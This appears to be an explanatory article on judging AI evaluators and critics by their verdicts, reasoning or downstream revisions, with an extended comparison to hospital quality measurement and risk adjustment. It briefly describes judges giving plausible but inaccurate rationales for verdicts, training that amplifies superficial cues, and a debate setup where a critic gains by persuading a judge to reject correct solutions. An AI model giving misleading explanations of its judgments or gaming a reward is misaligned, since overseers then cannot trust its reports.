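# Judging AI Evaluators by Their Results or by Their Reasoning

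## What an AI evaluator produces and the two ways to check it

An AI evaluator is a model that judges another model's output. Developers use evaluators to grade work that has no answer key and to produce scores for training other models. Early evaluators returned only a number. Many current ones also write a critique, a prose assessment of the output, so developers can check both the result and the reasoning. To check the result, they ask whether the judgment matched the right answer or whether the output improved. To check the reasoning, they ask whether the stated reasons are true and relevant to the question.

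Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *R-Align* where the two checks disagree. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Reply A sympathises, tells the user not to be too hard on themselves, and offers three bulleted suggestions. Reply B explains the role of the amygdala in public speaking anxiety, advises more practice and mentions exposure therapy. The evaluator correctly picks A, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan than a dense paragraph. The reference explanation is that A shows empathy while B is clinical and insensitive.

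Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, meaning a correct verdict supported by reasons that are wrong, trivial or beside the point. They found it even in strong models. The bad reason does no harm for this pair of replies, but it would matter for the next pair if the sympathetic reply were in plain prose and the cold one had bullets.

### From a score to a written judgment

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics, a short program can score answers against an answer key. Nobody can write an answer key for comforting a stranger, and paying people to read every attempt in a long training run would be slow and expensive. Instead, a reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a judgment of the reply.

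*RRC* (2026), a paper on using reward models in reinforcement learning, sorts them into discriminative and generative models. A discriminative reward model is a language model with its text output replaced by a single number, $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and reply $y$. Its training data are pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first reply is the better:

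$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the replies that people preferred get high probabilities. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from a reward model of this kind (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026). The score comes with no explanation, so a developer can't read why one reply beat another.

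A generative reward model writes out its reasons first, and a program then extracts the verdict from the text. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common version is "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a developer prompts a general-purpose language model to do the grading, with no special training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own model this way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes combining the model's judgments by voting and using them as feedback on open-ended questions. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, with reward models tailored to each field, and then merged the expert models into one.

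In the experiments of Lai and colleagues, another model first writes a reference reply to each prompt, and the model in training then writes its own. The evaluator compares the two. The new reply scores +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise, but a reply that is too much longer than the reference scores −1 even if it wins. A standard algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make winning replies more likely. The model in training receives only the score, not the evaluator's written analysis, so a bad reason can affect it only by changing which replies win.

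Critics are evaluators whose text does get used. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. An actor writes a draft in response to an instruction, a critic writes a critique of the draft, and the actor reads the critique and writes a revision. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had already compared revisions written with and without a critique. A bad reason in a critique can do direct harm because the actor may act on it.

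Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, list three decisions that a sound judgment has to get right: which criteria matter, how the replies compare on each criterion, and how those comparisons add up to a verdict. The bullet-point judge chose the wrong criterion. Reply A is easier to scan and should win if only scanning matters, but layout was the wrong basis for judging a reply to someone who had just been humiliated. A reference label tests only the final verdict, not the choice of criteria or the individual comparisons. Chen and colleagues also warn that a model trained only on labels may pick a winner from a cue such as length and then write whatever criteria support it.

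### Three meanings of "outcome"

Papers on evaluators often contrast "outcome" with "process" or "reasoning". They do not all mean the same thing by outcome.

Some papers measure an evaluator's results by label accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference answer or human preference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) defines its "outcome reward" as 1 when the evaluator's prediction matches the human label and 0 when it does not. Label accuracy is easy to measure because the replies and labels already exist, and no one has to use the verdicts to improve an output or train a model. On RewardBench, a widely used collection of labeled reply pairs, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0%, and 89.6% when its developers took a majority vote over six judgments.

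Others mean revision gain, $S(y_1) - S(y_0)$, where $S$ is a scoring function, $y_0$ the draft and $y_1$ the revision. Kim and colleagues use a related measure, "outcome-gain reward", in which a judge who never sees the critique awards 1 if the revision is better than the draft, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The baseline varies between papers. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models on human critiques, has a "downstream" test on mathematics, programming and difficult chat prompts. The test compares a model's direct answers with those it produces by sampling candidates, selecting among them and editing. Some of the improvement could come from the sampling and selection rather than the advice.

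Policy performance is an even less direct measure. It is how well a model does on separate tests after training with the evaluator's scores. Lai and colleagues used eight such tests, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, coding, instruction-following and conversation. Each evaluator they compared this way needed its own training run, which is one reason label accuracy remains the usual measure. But label accuracy is a doubtful substitute for policy performance. *Many Voices, One Reward* cites earlier work showing that reward models are "brittle proxies" for the quality of the models trained on them.

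The word "outcome" can change meaning within a single paper. Lai and colleagues call the reward for matching a label "outcome-supervised", but they also write of the "outcomes" of training. A reward could therefore be outcome-supervised and still lead to bad outcomes in training. To avoid confusion, "downstream" here refers only to revision gain and policy performance, not to label accuracy. Both measure a change in somebody's work, whereas label accuracy measures agreement with an existing judgment.

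### When the reasoning and the result disagree

Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and the result can be good or bad, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for a critic and an actor.

| Reasoning | Result | Typical case | Check of the result | Check of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | The critique names a real fault and the actor fixes it | Pass | Pass |
| Sound | Bad | The critique names a real fault that the actor cannot fix | Fail | Pass |
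| Unsound | Good | The critique is wrong or irrelevant, and a capable actor improves the draft anyway | Pass | Fail |
| Unsound | Bad | The critique invents a fault, and the actor damages the draft to remove it | Fail | Fail |

Examples of good advice that fails to improve the work are easy to find. In one from Kim and colleagues, an actor model had to write a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. A critic with 32 billion parameters proposed a redesign with varied line lengths, concrete sensory images, an emotional arc through the seasons and a length of 12 to 14 lines. A judging model rated this critique 8.67 out of 10, compared with 7.83 for one from a critic a quarter of the size. The actor used several of the larger critic's images but wrote 17 lines, one over the original limit. The smaller critic had suggested local repairs, such as tightening wordy lines and replacing generic metaphors, and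 the actor made them.

The larger critic's advice was less useful for getting a better poem out of that actor, but the critic was probably no worse at reading the poem. The example is limited evidence, since Kim and colleagues picked out cases with this pattern, and the "better" critique is better only by another model's rating. They warn against concluding that small critics are generally superior. Still, the case shows that a check of results measures the critic and actor together, so a developer who wants to grade the critic alone needs an additional check.

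The opposite mismatch makes the evaluator look better than it is. A strong actor told to revise may improve its draft whatever the critique contains, and someone who checks only the result will then credit the critique. Even a sound critique may not have caused the improvement, because the actor may have ignored it and fixed something else. Reading the critique alone won't show whether this happened, so someone has to compare it with the changes the actor made.

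Which combination an evaluator falls into also depends on which result is measured. Measured by label accuracy, the bullet-point judge combines unsound reasoning with a good result. If the same judge is used to train a model, the result may be bad, because over thousands of comparisons the model can learn that bullet points are rewarded. Lai and colleagues suspect that training does amplify whatever superficial cues the evaluator rewards. If they are right, measuring policy performance reveals a fault that measuring label accuracy misses.

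An evaluator can also fail a check of its reasoning even when its reasons are good. Lai and colleagues compare each evaluator's rationale with a single reference rationale, but they concede that several valid arguments may lead to the same verdict. They think good rationales rarely fail for this reason in practice, because the strongest models seldom fail the comparison. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how often weaker models give good reasons that the reference lacks.

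### Structure, process and outcome in health care

Medicine has argued over the same choice for much longer. In 1974 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine declared that "Quality should be measured by results". One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented, warning that an overemphasis on outcomes would set back efforts to improve medical practice. McAuliffe (1979) reviewed the dispute in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* and sided against any presumption in favour of outcomes. The best treatment can fail, sometimes for most patients, and patients routinely recover after poor treatment. These two cases correspond to the two mismatched rows of the table, which concern a draft rather than a patient.

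The standard vocabulary comes from the physician and researcher Avedis Donabedian. His 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005) distinguished three things an assessor might examine: structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what clinicians do, and outcome is what happens to patients, such as recovery, restored function or survival. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives current examples. The proportion of board-certified physicians is a structural measure, the percentage of people who receive a mammogram is a process measure, and the death rate from surgery is an outcome measure. Most publicly reported measures are process measures.

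The three categories overlap. AHRQ lists the percentage of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar "tested and controlled" as a process measure, even though control happens in the patient's body and is not something a clinic does. Donabedian had allowed for this. He described care as a chain in which each end is also a means to a further end, and he classified the intermediate ends as process.

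Label accuracy fits there too, as a counterpart to correct diagnosis, which can be checked without knowing what happened to the patients. Donabedian reports that the researcher Paul Lembcke checked one hospital's diagnostic reports. The hospital's pathologist had diagnosed uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65% of one type of procedure. The true figure was between 5 and 8%.

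Donabedian considered outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care but urged caution in using them. Many things besides care affect outcomes, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad outcome does not show where the fault lies. Judgments of process are less final and require someone to specify in advance what good practice is, but they may bear more directly on whether a doctor practised medicine properly.

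A later review by Jonathan Mant, *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), weighs process and outcome measures for comparing providers. Process measures are direct and more sensitive to differences in the quality of care. Outcome measures matter more in themselves and reflect things that are otherwise hard to record, such as a surgeon's manual skill. But two hospitals' outcomes may also differ because of chance, how they collected the data, or how ill their patients were to begin with. Risk adjustment tries to correct for the last of these. Mant considers refined outcome measures worthwhile only when variation in care is likely to cause substantial variation in outcome and the outcome is common enough to reveal a real difference.

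Both conditions also apply to critics. If an actor revises about equally well whatever advice it receives, revision gain will be a poor measure of the advice. If a critic's advantage is that it catches a dangerous error in one draft out of a thousand, a test on a few hundred drafts will probably miss that advantage.

McAuliffe's strongest point is that a good measure of an outcome can be a poor measure of what contributed to it. A death rate measures death very well but may measure the quality of care badly, because so much else affects it. Similarly, a score for the revision can be an excellent measure of the revision but a poor measure of the critique.

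Donabedian came to regard the contest between process and outcome as mistaken. In *Commentary on Some Studies of the Quality of Care*, Donabedian (1987) argued that both depend on the assumption that the care causes the result, so an assessor can use either measure if that assumption holds and neither if it does not. He recommended measuring both, since a discrepancy between them signals that one of the measures is defective or, occasionally, that a treatment does not work as everyone supposed.

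### How far the hospital comparison goes

In the simplest mapping, the patient corresponds to the draft, the clinician to the critic, the treatment to the critique, and recovery to an improved revision. Structure would include the critic's size and training data.

The patient is the weakest part of the medical analogy. A patient both has the illness and has to take the medicine, and McAuliffe notes that a substantial share of patients do not follow their treatment. In AI revision, the draft has the faults and a separate actor carries out the advice, so a comparison of critics has to account for both how bad the drafts were and how capable the actor is.

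Recovery is also an imprecise analogy. Death is unmistakable, and a failed software test is nearly as clear, but there is no such clear sign of a poem's quality. The score for a revised poem usually comes from another AI evaluator, whose reasoning may be no better than the critic's. Policy performance has no clear counterpart in patient care and is more like medical education, where an examiner's marks shape how a student will treat patients the examiner never meets.

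Checking a process often means checking a record of it. Medical assessors mostly work from clinical records, and Donabedian asked whether they were "rating the record or the care provided", since a good doctor may keep poor notes. Leonard Rosenfeld addressed this by separating the reasons for low ratings that poor record-keeping could explain from those it could not, and found that hospitals tended to rank similarly on both. The problem is harder with AI evaluators because a rationale is the evaluator's own record of its judgment, and the reasons in it may have played no part in the verdict. The judge that cited bullet points might have responded to the sympathy and given an inaccurate explanation.

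AI researchers are much better placed than hospitals to compare outcomes, because a draft is a file that can be revised repeatedly from the same starting point. A patient can go through an illness only once, so nobody can observe how the same person would have fared under another doctor. Kim and colleagues generate four critiques of the same draft, have the same actor revise it separately under each, and compare the four revisions.

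## Scoring a critique by the revision it produces

If an actor revises the same draft using four different critiques, a developer can rank the critiques by ranking the revisions, without defining what makes a critique good. Several research groups have based training rewards for critics on this idea, and one has based a benchmark on it.

The actor answers a prompt $x$ with a draft $y_0$, reads a critique $c$, and writes a revision $y$. The revision is then checked with a set of software tests, an answer key or another model, and the result becomes the critique's score. The actor's word choice is partly random, so the same critique can lead to a good revision on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

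### Critique utility

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, deal with this randomness by sampling several revisions. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), defines the utility of a critique as the probability that a revision written after reading it beats the draft:

$$CU(c \mid y_0, x) = P(y \succ y_0 \mid y \sim \pi_c)$$

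Here $\pi_c$ is the distribution of revisions that the actor produces under critique $c$. The estimate is an average over $M$ sampled revisions:

$$CU(c \mid y_0, x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} PS(y_j, y_0)$$

A judging model sets the preference score $PS$ to 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Yu and colleagues sample five revisions per critique and run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time because language models can favour whichever text comes first. Each critique therefore gets ten judgments.

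Suppose a critique points out that a news summary omits the court's ruling. Three of the five revisions beat the draft in both orders, which gives six points. The fourth wins once and ties once, for 1.5 points. The fifth garbles the ruling and loses both times. The total is 7.5 points out of 10, so the utility is 0.75.

This number measures how often the revision is better, regardless of how much better it is. A critique that reliably gets a comma fixed could score 1.0, while one that leads to three much better revisions and two worse ones would score 0.6.

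In training, the critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the method makes those with higher utility more likely. The target probability of a critique is its old probability multiplied by $e^{CU/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{CU/\beta}$ over the four critiques and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the other three critiques in the example had utilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55, the target would make the best critique about 2.1 times as likely as before and the worst about 0.3 times as likely. Each draft requires 40 judgments.

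The most informative baseline is a method Yu and colleagues call DPCO. The same judging model reads pairs of critiques and picks the better one, and the critic trains on those choices without using any revisions. They trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters with each method, on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. On 2,500 new prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, RCO beat DPCO for all five critics, by 4.6 to 11.4 points of utility on a 100-point scale. The best critic started from LLaMA-3-8B, which scored 75.8 untrained, 72.9 after DPCO and 84.3 after RCO. An untrained model almost nine times its size scored 82.2.

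GPT-4's preferences may overlap with those of the model that supplied the training judgments, so results on tasks with known answers are stronger evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 42% of first drafts were correct. Revisions guided by the LLaMA-3-8B critic were correct 58% of the time before training, 61% after DPCO and 71% after RCO. The gain on a set of basic programming problems was much smaller, from 39.3% to 41.1%.

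DPCO may have done worse because its critiques tended to be richer in analysis but vaguer about what to change. The actor hallucinated in response to one critique's instruction to cite academic studies.

### Rewards from tests and answer keys

When a critique is about code, the revised program can be scored by running tests, without a judging model. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method for training a code critic this way. The critic and the model that revises the program both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic was trained. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise.

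Few critiques lead to a working program when the problem is hard, so an untrained critic would rarely receive a reward. Xie and colleagues therefore started with examples. They ran each draft program, gave a model hints based on the results, such as the exact error message, and had it write a critique. The critic then learned to write similar critiques without the hints.

Reinforcement learning came next. The critic writes a group of critiques of one program, the actor revises once under each, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's:

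$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R(y_i)$ is the reward for revision $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight revisions pass, their critiques get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, that program provides no training signal for the critic.

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a collection of difficult competition problems. The table gives results after one revision, as percentages of all attempts. The critics had no access to the tests.

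| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first drafts) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, examples only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, full training | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The fully trained critic repaired slightly fewer programs than GPT-4o, but it did better overall because its critiques led the actor to break fewer working programs. Over five rounds of critique and revision, the pass rate rose to 16.24%.

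The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, an actor it had not trained with. One round of its critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with critiques from Qwen2.5-Coder without critic training (35.36%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

CTRL rewards only the revision. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also reward the verdict, in response to a failure of critics trained for verdicts alone. They first trained a critic on about 10,000 worked critiques, all with correct verdicts. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the critic's verdict accuracy was 80.6%, against 51.8% for an untrained model judging its own work. But the actor's success rate after revision was only 15.0%, compared with 14.5% for self-critique and 14.4% for first drafts. The trained critic often located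 errors without explaining how to fix them.

The RefCritic reward is $R_j + \lambda R_r$. The verdict term $R_j$ is 1 if the critic correctly judges the solution right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. The revision term $R_r$ is the share of sampled revisions that reach the correct answer, and it counts only when the original solution was wrong and the critic said so. With $\lambda = 1$, a critic that rejects a wrong solution earns 1.375 if three of eight revisions reach the correct answer. Accepting a correct solution earns 1, and any mistaken verdict earns 0.

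Sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with $\lambda = 0$ and then 300 with $\lambda = 1$. The actor's success rate rose to 21.2% on the 2025 AIME and from 45.8% to 55.7% on OlympiadBench, a larger collection of competition problems.

Most of this improvement came from the verdict term. With the verdict reward alone for the last 300 steps, the AIME figure still reached 19.6%, so the revision reward added 1.6 points there, and it added 2.1 on OlympiadBench. Better verdicts improve the final result by themselves because the actor revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, and so leaves unchanged any correct solution that the critic recognises. With a stronger base model, adding the revision reward raised the 2025 AIME result from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the 2024 one. There is fair evidence that the revision reward helps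 the weaker model, but little that it helps the stronger one.

*ProCrit* (2026) uses a similar pair of rewards for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text. It rewards the critic for scoring drafts accurately and for giving feedback that helps a frozen model correct them. It treats feedback with no visible effect as neutral to discourage generic comments.

### A benchmark that scores the correction

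*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses corrected answers to test critics instead of training them. Older benchmarks scored a critique by its verdict. To test this method, the researchers had graduate students examine critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques. But 26.0% of all the critiques combined a right verdict with a bad analysis, which missed the real error or reported an error in a correct solution. So about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts were only spuriously correct.

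RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to problems from eight sources, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions. The model under test reads a solution, criticises it step by step and then writes a corrected solution itself. Its score is the share of final answers that are correct. In one example, three people mow lawns for two hours, two of them taking 48 minutes per lawn and the third taking 24. The original solution rounds each person's total down to whole lawns and gets nine. The critique is that half-finished lawns count when people work together, and the corrected answer is ten.

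About half the solutions are correct to begin with, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. On other models' solutions, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6% and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models tested fell below 50%, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8%. When the models criticised their own solutions, o1-mini improved by 3.3 points on average and the other five got worse.

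Because the critic writes the correction, a misunderstanding between critic and actor cannot lower the score. But a model could ignore its own critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang, Li and colleagues told models to keep the steps before the first error, and 98 of 100 manually reviewed responses followed the required procedure. The score also depends on more than problem-solving ability. A mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B was the best of the six models at solving the problems directly, with 67.6%, but scored 58.7% when correcting other models' work.

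### The case for scoring revisions

Scoring a critique by the revision it produces doesn't require anyone to write a reference critique. For most work there is no single correct critique, and people often disagree about which of two is better. Yu and colleagues had three doctoral students compare pairs of critiques and pairs of revisions. Any two students agreed on 58.5 to 63% of the critique comparisons and 73.5 to 79.5% of the revision comparisons. If people judge revisions more consistently than critiques, revisions are a more reliable basis for scoring.

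Scoring revisions also gives credit for advice that no reviewer foresaw. A reference critique contains the faults its writer noticed, so a critic that finds a different fault may get a low mark. CTRL gives that critic full credit if the revised program works. Critiques from CTRL's trained critic led to larger rewrites than the untrained model's, with an average similarity between draft and revision of 0.31 compared with 0.48. A reviewer's list of known bugs might not have included "use a different algorithm".

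The strongest argument for scoring a critique by its revision is that the user usually wants a better draft. People's opinions of a critique can be poor predictors of whether it will lead to one. In the same human evaluation, people preferred the RCO critic's critiques to DPCO's by 8.5 percentage points, counting wins minus losses, and to the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's by 50.5. The margins for the resulting revisions were nearly identical, at 20.5 and 19.5 points. The argument is weaker when someone will read the critique itself, for instance to decide whether to approve a program. That reader needs the critique's reasons to be true, and a successful revision does not guarantee that they are.

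### When the check on the revision is wrong

Scoring a critique by its revision depends on a trustworthy check of that revision. Tests and answer keys come closest, but software tests are less reliable than they look. CTRL's training problems came from TACO, a public collection of programming problems with tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a TACO problem that asks for one integer divided by another, to within a thousandth. A model wrote a correct program that printed ten decimal places. TACO's tests compared the output with the stored answer as text, so the program failed, and a critique that led to it would have received no credit.

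Tests can also pass an incorrect program. *CodeHacker* (2026) measured the error rates of several test collections on a sample of competition problems. TACO's tests accepted about 16% of incorrect programs on problems where a plain comparison of outputs is enough. On problems that need a more flexible check, they rejected about 17% of correct programs, even with an improved checker. Xie and colleagues had removed about 7,600 of TACO's 26,443 problems because of noise in the data, so the error rates in their training may have been lower. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found in experiments that either kind of error can make reinforcement learning on code settle on a poor strategy or collapse.

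An answer key checks only a solution's final answer, so a revision can be marked correct even if it got there through faulty reasoning or, on a multiple-choice question, by guessing. Tang, Xiang and colleagues removed multiple-choice problems from RefCritic's training data.

For an essay or a conversation, another model has to judge the revision, so the reward reflects that model's biases. If the judge gives higher scores to long answers, critiques that ask for more detail will score well whether or not the detail helps. Kim and colleagues point out that even an accurate score doesn't show whether the actor used the critique.

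Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by training the same critic with six judges. The weakest judge, which picked the better reply only 54% of the time on RewardBench, produced a critic with a utility of 77.5. The other five, with accuracies between 70% and 90%, produced critics with utilities between 82.6 and 84.7, and the most accurate judge did not produce the best critic. A moderately good judge seems to be enough, at least when GPT-4 does the scoring. These figures would not reveal a bias that GPT-4 shared with the training judges.

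### When the actor cannot use the advice

A correct critique can also get no credit because the actor fails to act on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured this under near-ideal conditions. An actor had up to ten attempts at a problem. After a failed attempt, a feedback model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The actors included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models.

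Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of AIME problems when given detailed explanations as feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every actor levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On the AIME problems, even the best actors fell 15 to 25 points short. When Jiang and colleagues examined the remaining failures, the most common cause was that the actor did not take in clear and accurate feedback. These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. Even so, a reward based on revisions would have given those accurate explanations no credit.

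In RCO's results, critiques from one trained critic had a utility of 70.0 when LLaMA-2-7B revised the drafts and 92.1 when LLaMA-3-70B did, though each model was revising its own drafts and the larger one also improves more without help. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) separates the critique's effect from the model's unaided improvement by comparing revision under a critique with simply trying again.

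A critic trained with one actor learns to give feedback that actor can use, which is an advantage only as long as the developer keeps using the two together.

### Rewarding a critic for moving a judge

A related signal uses a judge in place of the actor, so no one revises the solution. The critic comments on a solution, the judge reads the solution and the comment, and the critic earns a reward if the judge reaches the right verdict.

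Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this as a side experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In their main experiments, one model plays both a solver and a critic, and a weaker, frozen model judges whether the solver's answer is correct. The solver's reward is the fraction $r$ of the judge's eight votes that go to it, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$. The critic therefore gains by making the judge reject the solution, even a correct one.

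In the side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used an answer key to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded the same model for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so with reasonable accuracy, so its trouble was in getting the judge to agree. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too hard to change, but they did not test which.

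The judge creates the same difficulty as an actor that ignores advice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, without any training, a critic helped a judge only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

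## How hospital comparisons allow for sicker patients

A hospital can have a high death rate because its patients were very ill when they arrived, just as a critic can score badly because its actor was weak. Risk adjustment tries to correct for this by comparing the number of deaths at a hospital with the number expected if the same patients had received average care.

### Observed and expected deaths

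Suppose that 2% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk patients in a country die. Hospital A treats mostly low-risk patients, while hospital B treats equal numbers of each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900 | 500 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 18 + 20 = 38 | 10 + 100 = 110 |
| Observed deaths | 38 | 88 |
| Crude death rate | 3.8% | 8.8% |
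| Observed ÷ expected | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Hospital B's crude death rate is more than twice Hospital A's. After adjusting for how sick the patients were, B looks better than A, because 22 fewer of its patients died than expected under average care, while A's result was exactly average.

Real comparisons use many more than two risk groups. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2010), in *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*, studied three operations on patients of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events, to estimate each patient's risk of death from age, sex, race, the urgency of the operation, local income and other recorded illnesses. The expected number of deaths at a hospital is the sum of its patients' risks:

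$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ died and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the patient's estimated risk of dying. Multiplying the ratio by the average death rate gives a risk-adjusted rate. If the average were 5%, A's adjusted rate would be 5% and B's would be 4%. In England, publishers multiply the ratio by 100 and call the result a standardised mortality ratio, so A would score 100 and B 80.

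Each ratio compares a hospital with average care for its own patients, not with the other hospital, so B can have the better ratio even if a patient would be equally safe at either. Suppose 23 low-risk and 15 high-risk patients died at A, and 13 low-risk and 75 high-risk patients died at B. Then about 2.6% of low-risk patients and 15% of high-risk patients died at each hospital. B gets the better ratio only because it has more high-risk patients, whom both hospitals treat better than average. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* (Evans, Seaton and Manktelow, 2013) examined this problem in 11 British units for newborn babies, where it may be especially serious because the units provide different levels of care.

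### Severity that nobody recorded

A model can adjust only for what is in the records. If A's 100 high-risk patients were unusually frail, with a true risk of 30%, the expected number of deaths should be 48. A's 38 actual deaths would then give a ratio of 0.79, about as good as B's. But if nobody recorded frailty, the model would still predict 38 deaths and rate A as average.

In *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) call it a myth that statistical adjustment solves this problem. Some of the missing factors may be unknown to medicine, so better record-keeping would not capture them all. Hospitals can also differ in which patients they count. A hospital near a hospice may discharge dying patients whom another hospital would keep, which lowers its count of deaths in hospital. Dimick and colleagues reduced this distortion by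 also counting deaths outside hospital within 30 days of the operation.

### When a risk factor means different things in different hospitals

Adjustment can even make a fair comparison unfair. A typical model estimates how much each risk factor raises the chance of death and assumes the amount is the same at every hospital. Jon Nicholl, one of Lilford's co-authors, pointed out that this assumption can bias the results if the true relationship between a risk factor and death varies between hospitals. Researchers call this mistake the constant risk fallacy.

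*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of two hospitals that each treat 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of comorbidity, meaning illness besides the main diagnosis. The risk of death rises from 2% at the lowest level to 57% at the highest. Care is equally good at both hospitals, and each has the expected 1,500 deaths.

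Now suppose one hospital records comorbidity correctly and the other under-records it. For instance, the second hospital records half of the patients who belong at the second-lowest level as being at the lowest. Its patients then look healthier than they are, so its expected deaths fall from 1,500 to 743 and its standardised ratio rises from 100 to 202. The adjustment makes the second hospital look twice as deadly as the first, even though their raw counts were equal and gave a fair comparison.

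The same thing can happen when every record is accurate. Emergency patients are usually seriously ill, so a model assigns them a high risk. If one hospital often admits people with minor injuries as emergencies, the model predicts too many deaths there and the hospital's ratio is too low. Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether a patient's recorded value would change at a different hospital. Age, sex and the deprivation of the patient's home area would stay the same, but comorbidity and emergency status might change.

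Mohammed and colleagues looked for such effects at four hospitals in the English West Midlands, with published ratios from 88 to 143. The ratios, which the national press published every year, came from a model developed by the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London. The researchers tested whether each risk factor's relationship with death at the four hospitals differed from the model's national estimate. Emergency admission raised the odds of death by between 38% and 355% more than the model allowed for, depending on the hospital and the year.

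Admission policy was a plausible explanation. Between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency patients left or died on the day they arrived, and their death rate was less than half that of other emergency patients. George Eliot Hospital, which had the ratio of 143, had the lowest share of these short stays in all three periods studied. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* recounts that the *Daily Telegraph* had reported, based on that ratio, that George Eliot might be the most dangerous hospital in England.

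Comorbidity records also looked unreliable. The hospital with the ratio of 88 recorded the most comorbidity, but its crude death rate, lengths of stay and readmissions did not suggest that its patients were sicker. Over time all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, and the discrepancy in the comorbidity factor faded.

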